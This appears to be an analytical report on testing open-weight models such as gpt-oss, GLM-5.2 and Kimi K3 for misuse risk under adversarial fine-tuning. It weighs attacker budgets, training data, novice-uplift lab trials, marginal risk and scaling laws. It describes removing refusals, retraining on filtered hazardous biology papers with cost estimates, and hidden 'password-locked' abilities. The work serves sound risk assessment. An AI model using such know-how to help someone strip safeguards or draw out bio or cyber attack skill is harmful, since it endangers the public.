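- state what computing power, expertise and data a low-resource attacker would have
- report refusals before and after training, separately from failures of ability
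- give clear criteria for classifying a model as "High"

ProtocolQA was emphasized because it was the only one of the four biology tests OpenAI was using on which o3 had not beaten the expert benchmark. Whether a model counted as "High" could therefore depend on one skill. The check was also worthwhile because an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI had to rerun all the models.

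METR had asked about low-resource attackers, and OpenAI responded by adding the description with the seven-figure budget. METR considers the request fulfilled, but the description better fits a well-funded group. According to the model card, OpenAI left estimates of the attack's cost for later. Without them, the study doesn't show whether someone with $10,000 could have produced the same biology scores.

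METR counts five of its urgent recommendations as implemented and its request for clear criteria as only partly addressed. OpenAI publishes expert scores as indicative thresholds for individual tests, but doesn't say which of them a model must exceed to count as "High". When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the model was below "High", although they can see that it fell short of experts on two tests.

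METR also points out that if a biology start-up did major retraining for its own purposes and then published the weights, other people could build on that work. OpenAI's threat model excluded this case, so METR wasn't asked to assess it.

### What the attack left out

The researchers list several reasons why they may have underestimated the model. Their data sets were fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills. The cyber data, for instance, had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. The researchers also used simple tools, although others have improved performance by having several copies of a model divide up the work.

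The small data sets are a serious limitation for a test of a rich attacker. OpenAI gave its attacker a large budget for computing, which is usually the cheap part of training, but used data that it describes as relatively small-scale. At the earlier illustrative price of $50 per example, $1 million would buy 20,000 expert-written examples.

It also didn't try further pre-training on the hazardous documents it had filtered out. The computing would probably be cheap. gpt-oss-120b uses about 5.1 billion of its weights for each token, so training it on 305 million tokens, as in the *Deep Ignorance* attack, would take about 6.5 H100-hours, or $19, at the efficiency assumed earlier. Models of this type are awkward to train, so the cost could be several times higher, but it would still be a tiny part of a seven-figure budget.

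OpenAI's researchers infer that adding biology text back to gpt-oss's training data may not bring quick gains. As well as filtering out hazardous text, OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of data from several biology sources, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had the full amount. But halving general biology data is different from removing specific hazardous facts, and the researchers acknowledge that restoring the removed documents might improve the model further.

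### How the conclusions have aged

In November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) described testing under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open-weight release. Government institutes tested important open-weight models that year without adversarial fine-tuning.

In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, with cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI didn't test a version with its safeguards removed, and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

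In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind closed models. The gap was 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI made no special effort to improve the models' performance and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

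The gpt-oss study gives some support for "slightly". Fine-tuning added little to that model's hacking scores, and GLM-5.2, like gpt-oss, didn't refuse when CAISI asked it to develop exploits. Testing the released model may therefore show roughly what an attacker could get from it. But this inference rests on one older model, and it doesn't extend to biology, where fine-tuning raised the gpt-oss scores a lot. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on biology and found it only a few months behind leading closed models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The model refused none of the tasks, so at least refusals weren't hiding its knowledge.

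The 0% score on cyber ranges no longer describes open-weight models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, with no fine-tuning by the testers. The network had no active defenders and wasn't one of the ranges OpenAI used, but OpenAI's were mostly easy and every model had failed them. Moonshot has since published the model's weights, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b, so it is much harder for a small group to run or retrain.

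The comparison with o3 is also dated. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in a new family, including the cheapest, as "High" in both biology and cybersecurity. By September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had placed Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, one could match GPT-5.6's cyber abilities between November 2026 and February 2027. AISI warns that the gap it measured may not hold after closed models' large jumps in April 2026.

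Better general abilities could also change what fine-tuning achieves. In 2025, gpt-oss failed at hacking largely because it managed long tasks badly, which limited what cyber training could add. A newer model that plans well and recovers from mistakes might gain more from the same 264 challenges, or might already solve most of them. AISI's results don't show which is more likely, because when a model stalls on a range, AISI can't tell whether it lacks the security skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long attack.

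Training methods have improved since August 2025, so OpenAI's failure to bring gpt-oss-120b to "High" is now weaker evidence about what someone could do with it. The finding that the model added little to the risk from open models has held up better, because stronger open models are now available. An attacker who can run and retrain GLM-5.2 has little reason to start with gpt-oss.

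## Does an attacker who can write the training data already have the skill?

OpenAI remarked that some of its biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has, which suggests a problem for any test that uses expert-written examples. To write a correct answer to a troubleshooting question, someone has to know why the experiment failed. An attacker who can write 2,000 such answers can already troubleshoot, so a model trained on them gives the attacker nothing new. On this view, a low B* is no cause for concern, because the attackers who could supply the data don't need the model.

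The objection is weak when the skill is latent, because the training examples then don't have to contain the skill. Eight worked solutions restored most of the hidden mathematical ability in the password-locked models, but someone who can write eight correct solutions can't necessarily solve the rest of the test. When the skill has to be taught, the strength of the objection depends on who writes the examples, who uses the trained model, and whether the training needs written answers.

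### An expert working alone

The objection is right about a specialist who writes every example and then uses the model alone. Fine-tuning might save such a person time, but it could easily take more time than it saves. At two examples an hour, 600 examples take 300 hours. If the specialist also needs half an hour to diagnose a real failure, the model must diagnose 600 of them to save the time spent writing examples, and one person's project is unlikely to produce that many. The specialist would recover that time sooner in hacking, where an attacker might try the same skill on thousands of targets.

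Experts gain from models mostly through abilities the models already have. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents now let expert users test and iterate on far more designs than before. OpenAI reports that a model, working in a loop with a laboratory and without human guidance, improved a standard cloning procedure. The best combination of changes made the procedure 79 times as efficient, although human scientists still had to carry out the procedure and the gain was specific to that set-up. The model makes experts faster, which belongs in a risk assessment but is little evidence of how easily someone could teach the model more.

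### One expert, many novices

The objection fails when one person writes the data and other people use the model. Suppose a specialist spends 1,000 hours writing 2,000 examples. If a novice needs 100 hours of supervision, the specialist could have trained ten people in that time. The fine-tuned model can help ten thousand people whenever they ask, without the specialist ever having to meet them.

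The specialist could also have written a handbook, which novices could copy just as freely, so the fair comparison is between the model and a good handbook. Unlike a handbook, a model can respond to the particular experiment that went wrong and explain the same point again in different words. The laboratory trials described below give some evidence of how much this helps in practice.

The specialist may have no harmful purpose. In METR's example, a biology start-up that retrains a model and publishes the weights could increase the model's dangerous capabilities by accident. The objection is true of the start-up's scientists, who already have the skill, but not of the people who download the model.

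OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* says that using data beyond a novice's expertise helps estimate an upper bound on how much the model could help novices. That is reasonable for novices who have to do the training themselves, but the estimate isn't an upper bound for those who can download a model that a well-staffed company has trained on more or better data than OpenAI used.

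### Data that no single person could write

Attackers can also train on material they don't understand. They only have to collect the papers used in the *Deep Ignorance* attack, not read them. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take over 7,300 hours, or more than three and a half years of full-time work.

The comparison makes the model look somewhat more useful than it is. A person with a specific problem would search the papers rather than read them all, and training on them raised the model's score only modestly. A trained model would help most with problems that need facts from several papers that nobody would think to look up together, but multiple-choice questions barely measure this ability.

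Useful knowledge may also be spread among several people, and two of OpenAI's biology tests show how unevenly it is distributed among experts. On the tacit knowledge test, the experts' most common answers scored higher than a strong individual's. For TroubleshootingBench, PhD scientists wrote out protocols they had used and couldn't find online, then described what would happen if someone performed a particular step wrongly. OpenAI gave 52 of these problems to 12 other PhD scientists, and a strong scientist in that group missed nearly two thirds of them, although each problem's author knew the answer.

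A model trained on everyone's protocols might therefore know more than any one contributor. The model would combine what they know, so no contributor would need the whole skill. But neither test shows that a model can join separate contributions into a working plan, which is much harder than pooling knowledge by picking the most popular answer to a multiple-choice question.

Some useful training data already exist in records people kept while doing their jobs. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took records from real drug discovery and genomics projects, hid what the laboratory decided to do next, and asked AI agents to choose. Someone with a copy of such records could train a model on the scientists' past decisions without being able to make such decisions personally. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria over 20 tasks. Using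 one-sentence hints, Reilly and colleagues found that the agents had the knowledge they needed. Some of the judgement needed to make these decisions may therefore be latent in the models, in which case a much smaller set of records might be enough to bring it out.

### Learning from a grader

With reinforcement learning, an attacker only has to recognise success, which is often much easier than achieving it. In OpenAI's hacking exercises, for example, a grader checks whether the model found the hidden text. The exercises came from public competitions, whose organisers had done the skilled work of designing them. An attacker who knew machine learning but couldn't solve any of the 264 exercises could still train a model on them.

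Setting a problem can also be easier than solving it. Someone who changes one step in a working protocol knows which step is wrong, even if anyone else would struggle to find it. OpenAI made its protocol-debugging data this way. The method still relies on the skill of whoever wrote the original protocol. It also produces misleading examples if the change makes no difference, and a novice might not notice.

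In these cases the model contributes by making thousands of attempts and learning from the few that work. This is practical only if each attempt takes little time and money. The earlier reinforcement learning example involved 80,000 attempts. A program could grade that many answers to programming problems at little expense. If every attempt were a laboratory experiment costing $50, the total would be $4 million, and many experiments take days.

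Laboratory robots could reduce the cost. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that combine biology with software, includes a trial in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran a protocol that assembled DNA on a liquid-handling robot. The trial covered one standard procedure and required specialised equipment, so a grader still helps an unskilled attacker much more in hacking than in biology.

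### Harmless data from a related field

The last way around the objection is to train on harmless data and rely on the model to generalise. For example, training a model on examples of failed brewing experiments might improve its diagnosis of failures in more dangerous work. Honest teachers could write all the examples, and nobody involved would need the harmful skill.

OpenAI's researchers mentioned this possibility but didn't measure it. Their biology data mixed specialist material with ordinary chemistry questions, translation exercises and web-browsing tasks, so it's unclear from the results which part helped.

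The Wikipedia experiment in *Deep Ignorance* suggests that unrelated data can restore knowledge a model once had but can't teach it knowledge it never had. Data from a closely related field could be better at teaching new knowledge. Testers can check this with little effort by training one copy of the model on the related field alone and then testing it on the dangerous one.

### Can text carry hands-on skill?

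If part of a laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, meaning that people can't put it into words, an expert's examples can't pass that part on to novices through a model. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship and not from reading.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak reply that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They also distinguish muscle memory from expert judgement that people could write down but usually don't.

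If that is right, text can convey some of what takes longest to learn. An expert could write down the judgement, and novices could learn the manual techniques by practising. Revill and Jefferson (2023) similarly hold that information technology has partly eroded some kinds of tacit knowledge. However, Jia and colleagues base their estimates on their own years in laboratories, not on a trial.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed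 the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This surprised the forecasters. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 27% with AI and 12% without. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

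The AI group did better on smaller measures. More of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which fits Olvera's view that people learn manual work better from a demonstration than from text.

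An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory points in the same direction but is far too small to be conclusive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten novices attempted a three-day task. Three of the five with an AI model finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still lead by at least that much about 26% of the time by chance. An expert also helped anyone who got stuck. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none.

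Poor manual skill explains only part of the low success rates. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and notebooks from the 153-person trial, looking at a DNA assembly task in which participants had to choose materials and a method before doing any laboratory work. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis had counted 56 as choosing correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29.

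People who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench, so the others might not have reached 41% even with better advice. Still, the models had often given wrong answers to a question that needed no manual skill. Fine-tuning on good data could fix this kind of error, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

Models help novices much more when the whole task is on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that AI may help considerably more with digital analysis than with physical work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they outperformed experts on three of the four tests with an expert score. The models working alone often did better than the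 novices using them, so the novices weren't using the models' full abilities. Teaching a model more wouldn't by itself solve this problem, because some users would still not know what to ask.

Findings from the UK's AISI are more worrying. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, and AISI's internal studies found novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI help. The second finding could conflict with the 153-person trial, or AISI may have used easier tasks or better models.

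Neither laboratory trial used a model fine-tuned on practical know-how. Both compared ordinary models with the internet, so they don't show how much an expert's 2,000 examples would add. They do show that a model can score high on written questions and still do little to improve people's laboratory work. A teachability test that ends with written questions therefore measures how little data a model needs to learn to give good advice, which is only part of what a novice needs. Repeating a laboratory trial at every data budget isn't practical. The 153-person trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to a METR post (2026) by one of the trial's authors. The same author warns that such trials may underestimate or overestimate real effects, and that studying how AI helps teams of experts will be even harder.

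### Recording who could have made the data

For each part of the training data, evaluators should record who could have produced it and at what cost. OpenAI's description of its biology data is detailed enough to attempt the first half:

| Part of the gpt-oss biology data | Who could probably have produced it |
|---|---|
| Public sets of biology questions | Anyone who can download them |
| Published protocols with errors added by o3 | Someone with programming skills and access to a capable model |
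| Tacit knowledge material made with Gryphon Scientific | Specialists in dangerous biological agents |
| Tasks used to train OpenAI's web research tool | A well-resourced AI company |

OpenAI didn't publish the costs, or the score the model would have reached without the specialist material. Testers can measure that score by leaving out one part of the data at a time and retraining. In the troubleshooting case, suppose the 2,000 examples are 1,200 that testers found free online, 500 altered protocols that cost $2 each, and 300 specialist-written answers that cost $50 each. The whole set costs $16,000, including $15,000 for the specialists' answers.

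If the model still answers 50 of the 100 questions correctly without the specialists' 300 examples, an attacker can reach the required score with $1,000 of data and no expertise in biology. If it answers only 35, the result depends on the specialists, and the objection holds for any attacker who can't find or hire one. Evaluators should also record whether a company or university would have an ordinary reason to produce the specialists' examples and publish the trained model.

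## Is the result a fact about the model or about the attacker?

A score reached after training depends on the trainer as well as the model, so one can object that teachability doesn't separate their contributions. If expert examples and skilled engineering produced the 40 extra answers in the troubleshooting case, calling the model dangerous wrongly attributes the gain to the model.

*Deep Ignorance* acknowledges part of this, saying that the risks of an open-weight model depend partly on the resources and goals of outsiders, which the developer can't control. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, make a related criticism of capability thresholds in general. AI companies mostly use a model's capabilities as a stand-in for risk, which often leaves out who might attack and how. Safety engineers usually express risk as the severity of a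 harm combined with its likelihood. US aviation guidance, for example, says that failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

Risk depends on both the model and the attacker, as it does with any tool. A locksmith can open more doors than a beginner with the same lock picks, but if the locksmith opens more doors with one set than with another, the difference is due to the picks. Testers can make the same comparison by keeping the examples, the engineers and the effort constant and changing only the model. If one model scores 60 and another scores 35, the engineers' skill doesn't explain the gap, provided they searched for good training settings for both.

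The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, also treats risk as a combination of where people will use a model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced group could get out of it by fine-tuning, and how well society could withstand the harm. The same model can therefore be acceptable to release at one time but not at another. The framework recommends one overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor, so it doesn't show how much of the risk comes from the model itself.

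### What the model adds to the data

A simple table can separate the contributions. Suppose an attacker may or may not have a set of specialist examples, and may or may not have the model. These chances of a successful attack are invented:

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Without the data | 1% | 3% |
| With the data | 3% | 10% |

An attacker who has only the data reads the examples as a handbook. An attacker who has both trains the model on them.

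For someone who already has the data, adding the model raises the chance of success by 7 percentage points, from 3% to 10%. For someone without the data, the model adds only 2 points, from 1% to 3%. The other 5 points come from combining the model and the data (10 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 5). They can't be credited to either one alone, because taking away either removes all 5, and splitting them equally would only be a convention.

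The size of the combined effect also depends on whether it is measured in ratios or percentage points. The model alone triples the chance of success, and so does the data alone. Tripling the 1% baseline twice gives 9%, which is nearly the 10% in the table, so in ratios the combination adds almost nothing beyond the two separate effects. Percentage points are more useful here because they translate into numbers of attacks. Giving the model to 1,000 attackers who already have the data leads to 70 more successes.

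A developer controls the release of the model but usually not the data, so it needs to know what share of attackers could get the data. If 10% could, releasing the model adds 2.5 points on average (0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 2). If half could, it adds 4.5. This share is likely to be larger for more teachable skills.

Real numbers for such a table are hard to find. The 153-person laboratory trial compared people with and without ordinary models, which corresponds only to the top row. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk from attackers with and without AI in nine scenarios, and finds that total risk is higher with AI in seven. The increase came from the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success, and the damage per attack. The table covers only the chance of success, so it would miss people who attempt an attack only because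 a model makes it look feasible. The paper advises against using its exact figures for decisions.

A model with search tools sometimes scores high but adds little, because the attacker could use the same tools directly, as *Deep Ignorance* notes. Such tools would raise the table's figure for the chance of success without the model. If reading the documents alone gave an attacker a 9% chance, the model would add only one percentage point. To measure how much the model adds, testers have to give the same documents and search tools to people who don't have the model.

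### Comparing a release with existing models

Most attackers today would have access to some model. Suppose the best open-weight model already available, trained on the same data, gives an attacker an 8% chance of success. The new release then adds 2 percentage points, rather than the 7 it would add for an attacker with no model.

This difference is the new model's marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made the idea central to the debate about open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define it as how much these models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technology, such as web search. In their method, researchers identify the threat and the attackers' resources, describe the existing risk and defences, and look for evidence that open models add to the risk. They then consider how easily society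 could defend against the increase, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues judged six of seven earlier misuse studies incomplete by this standard. They add that these studies aren't necessarily wrong, but are insufficient to show an increased risk.

Of their two examples, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers and defenders had long had tools for this. That was in early 2024, and today's much more capable models would need a new assessment. They found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people. Someone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once that model is online, people with no expertise can use it. Photoshop could already produce such images, but using it took more skill.

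The answer depends on the baseline testers choose. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several, including human performance, the technology of an earlier year, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reports that developers do not consistently say which kind of baseline they use.

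According to Williams and colleagues, at least six companies referred to competitors' models in their safety policies, explicitly or implicitly, as of October 2025. OpenAI's policy, for instance, lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

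The 8% baseline is correct only if attackers would use the older model. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know it can help them, or may find it hard to switch. If half would use the older model and half would use none, the baseline falls to 5.5% and the new model adds 4.5 points. Two models may also be more useful together than either is alone. Fine-tuning only the new model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, instead overstates the marginal risk.

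For teachability, the comparison is between the budgets the two models need. Suppose the older model needs 1,500 examples to reach 50 correct answers on the troubleshooting test and the new one needs 840. The release then mainly helps attackers who can get at least 840 examples but fewer than 1,500. None of the four attackers described earlier falls in that range, since the specialist can write 600 and the organised group can buy 2,000. If the new model needed only 500, the specialist would gain an ability that no existing model offered. A large improvement in teachability can therefore add less risk than a smaller one, depending on how many examples attackers can get.

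### When small increases add up

Suppose an attacker with the data succeeds 10% of the time, and each new open-weight model adds 2 percentage points, an increase every developer considers acceptable. After ten more releases, the attacker succeeds 30% of the time. The absolute risk, meaning the attacker's total chance of success, has tripled, although no developer has broken its own rule.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* calls the marginal risk of gpt-oss small but concedes this point. It says developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could bring open models to "High" or "Critical" capability even if no single release is a clear jump. Open models have advanced since then, as Kimi K3's attack on a simulated network showed, but it is unclear how much of that progress came in small steps.

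Other industries use a stricter version of the comparison. Ziosi and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. This protection is missing when an AI company accepts a small increase in risk over a baseline that keeps rising.

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed, for example at the technology of 2023. If the attacker with data but no model represents that baseline, the reported increase in the example would clearly grow, from 7 points to 27 over the ten releases. Someone would still have to decide how large an increase is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues note that company safety frameworks typically have no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike the rules in aviation or nuclear power. Absolute risk is also harder to estimate than the difference in risk between two models, because catastrophes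 are rare and there is little evidence about them.

Some critics reject marginal risk altogether. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* calls it an excuse to keep building dangerous systems, and compares AI developers to a virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The comparison fits accidents better than misuse. A second careless laboratory adds its own risk of an accident, but an attacker who already has one model may gain little from another like it. Harm can also add up across users. Williams and colleagues expect harm from bad health advice to grow with the number of people using risky models, even if those models are no worse than the ones already available.

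A reply under the post describes another way marginal risk can mislead. In its example, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. With two developers, the chance of at least one disaster is already 96% (1 − 0.2²). The third raises it to 99.2%, so its marginal risk is only 3.2 points. That figure is small because the other two already make a disaster very likely, and all three developers could use it to excuse themselves.

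Still, a developer that holds back the new model in the example prevents only 2 points of risk, however high the total is. Marginal risk is the right measure of what that decision changes. Absolute risk shows whether society needs better defences or a rule that applies to every developer.

### Prevention and blame

We can choose how to prevent an attack by comparing what each possible measure would change, without deciding who is most at fault. In the example, keeping the data away from an attacker who has the new model lowers the chance of success from 10% to 3%. Withholding the new model lowers it only to 8%, because the older one is still available. Protecting the data is therefore more effective, even though the model and the data made equal contributions in the original table. For fake sexual images, Kapoor and colleagues think it generally isn't feasible to stop the spread of the underlying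 models, many of which run on a phone or laptop. But they think it is feasible to crack down on the distribution of versions tailored to this abuse.

Attribution matters after harm has occurred, when someone has to decide who should pay compensation or be punished. Blame depends on what people contributed, knew, intended and could reasonably have done. A university that published troubleshooting examples for its students may have supplied something essential to an attack without doing anything wrong. Kapoor and colleagues say it is unclear how responsibility is divided between the developer and the users of an open model. Casper and colleagues add that accountability is harder to determine when many people modify and redistribute a model, often in different countries.

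Under a common legal test, a person's actions cause a harm if it would not have happened "but for" those actions. Suppose 100 attackers have both the data and the new model, and ten succeed. If the model never makes an attack less likely to work, about three of the ten would have succeeded with the data alone, so the model was necessary in seven cases. By the same reasoning, the data was also necessary in seven. The two shares add up to more than 100% because at least five of the attacks needed both. If the attackers could have used the older model instead, eight would have succeeded anyway, so the new model was necessary in only two.

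Courts don't always use this test when several parties contribute to the same harm, so the new model's developer could be liable even though the test might clear it in most cases. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable. Williams and colleagues think the case against an AI company could be particularly strong if it recognised a risk, added safeguards, and then weakened them because a competitor had done less, since the company could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

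## Do larger models need less data to learn a new skill?

Larger models usually learn from fewer examples, so an attacker's dataset that is too small to teach today's models a dangerous skill might be enough for a larger one. The evidence comes mostly from harmless tasks such as programming and translation. It mostly supports this pattern, but estimates of how much data a larger model saves vary too widely to predict B* for a dangerous skill.

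### The scaling law for transfer

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's performance to quantities such as its size. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, looked for one that describes how much pre-training helps with a new subject. They trained some models from scratch on Python, a programming language, and pre-trained others on English text before fine-tuning them on Python. They then worked out how much extra Python a from-scratch model would have needed to match a fine-tuned model of the same size. They call this amount the effective data transferred, or D_T. When fine-tuning data was scarce, it followed a simple formula:

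D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

- D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, in characters.
- N is the number of weights, leaving out those that only represent the vocabulary and the positions of tokens.
- k is a constant that sets the overall amount of transfer, here 19,000.
- α describes how fast D_T grows with the fine-tuning data, here 0.18.
- β describes how fast D_T grows with the size of the model, here 0.38.

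Ten times as much fine-tuning data multiplies D_T by only 1.5 (10^0.18), while a model ten times as large multiplies it by 2.4 (10^0.38). The larger model can therefore reach the same D_T with about 130 times less fine-tuning data (10^(0.38/0.18)), which Hernandez and colleagues round to 100. For example, the formula gives a D_T of about 480 million characters both for a model with 100 million weights fine-tuned on 39 million characters of Python and for a model with a billion weights fine-tuned on 300,000 characters.

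Equal D_T doesn't guarantee equal performance, because the formula compares each model with a model of the same size trained from scratch. Treating equal D_T as equal performance is still a reasonable approximation when data is scarce, because larger models trained from scratch on little data performed hardly better than smaller ones.

### Why the factor of 130 is not a forecast

Hernandez and colleagues also pre-trained models on an equal mix of English and code in other programming languages. β stayed at 0.38, but α fell to 0.096 and k rose to 210,000. The same calculation gives a factor of 10^(0.38/0.096), or about 9,000.

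The factor is so large because extra Python made little difference to these models, which had already learned a lot about programming. Ten times as much Python raised D_T by only about 25%. The calculated saving grows without limit as α approaches zero, even though a low α means only that extra data makes little difference. In the troubleshooting case, where the model needed 840 examples, a model ten times larger would need six or seven if the factor were 130, and about a tenth of one example if it were 9,000.

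Hernandez and colleagues fitted the law only to Python, and say it is unclear whether it would hold for training on demonstrations or for reinforcement learning. The law also describes how well a model predicts the next token, which isn't the same as how many experiments it can diagnose. It applies only when data is scarce. When there was a lot of Python to train on, small pre-trained models did worse than models trained from scratch, as if their earlier training had made them harder to change.

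Greater size doesn't always increase transfer. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) fitted the same kind of law to models that interpret heart recordings. On all six tasks, the exponent for model size was negative, so pre-training saved relatively more data for smaller models. The comparison is again with from-scratch models of the same size, so this doesn't show that larger models needed more data overall. But it is a reason not to assume that β is positive in a new field.

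### Translation and summarisation

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, studied something closer to teaching a task by demonstration. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 16 billion weights on translation from English to German and Chinese, and on summarising news articles. Their law describes the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the correct output:

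loss = A / (X^α × D^β) + E

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and X is either model size or the amount of pre-training data. E is the loss that remains however large X and D become, and A is a constant. The exponents α and β have the same general role as in the earlier law, but their values aren't comparable between the two laws.

With the loss held constant, the exponents give the following savings in fine-tuning data when training adjusts all the weights:

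| Task | Model twice as large | Twice the pre-training data | Model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 11 times less | 2.6 times less | 2,900 times less |
| English to Chinese | 5 times less | 2.3 times less | 270 times less |
| Summarisation | 7 times less | 2.4 times less | 570 times less |

The last column is much less reliable than the others. The largest fine-tuning set was only 45 times the size of the smallest for English to German, and only 9 times for summarisation, so the experiments never compared data sets whose sizes differed by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Savings of 5 to 11 times for a model twice as large are at least on the scale that Zhang and colleagues tested. The Python law gives about 4 times for the same doubling.

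The calculation gives no usable answer for LoRA, which trains a small set of numbers added to the model. The exponents for English to Chinese imply that a tenfold larger model would need 2.5 trillion times less data. As with Python, this happens because extra examples barely improved the result, so the formula implies that a smaller model would need an absurd number of them to match a larger one.

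Zhang and colleagues say their results depend heavily on the task. Their 16-billion-parameter English–Chinese model did worse than the law predicted, which they attribute partly to problems during its pre-training. A larger model may therefore not need less data than a smaller one if its pre-training went badly.

### Models that never saw the subject

Translation models have seen both languages in pre-training, but a safety tester may be more interested in a subject that the developer filtered out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with hazardous biology. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested how the effect of filtering changes with model size. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject.

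One method removed whole medical documents from the training data. Another, token removal, replaced only the medical tokens with a placeholder. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the compute. For document removal, the figure was about a 30th. By this measure, both methods were more effective for larger models.

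The figure of 7,000 is less precise than it looks. The largest model took very roughly 1,000 times as much compute to train as the smallest, so the figure appears to rely on extrapolating the curve for unfiltered models below the smallest one. It also measures how little medicine the model learned in pre-training, not how hard it is to teach the model medicine afterwards.

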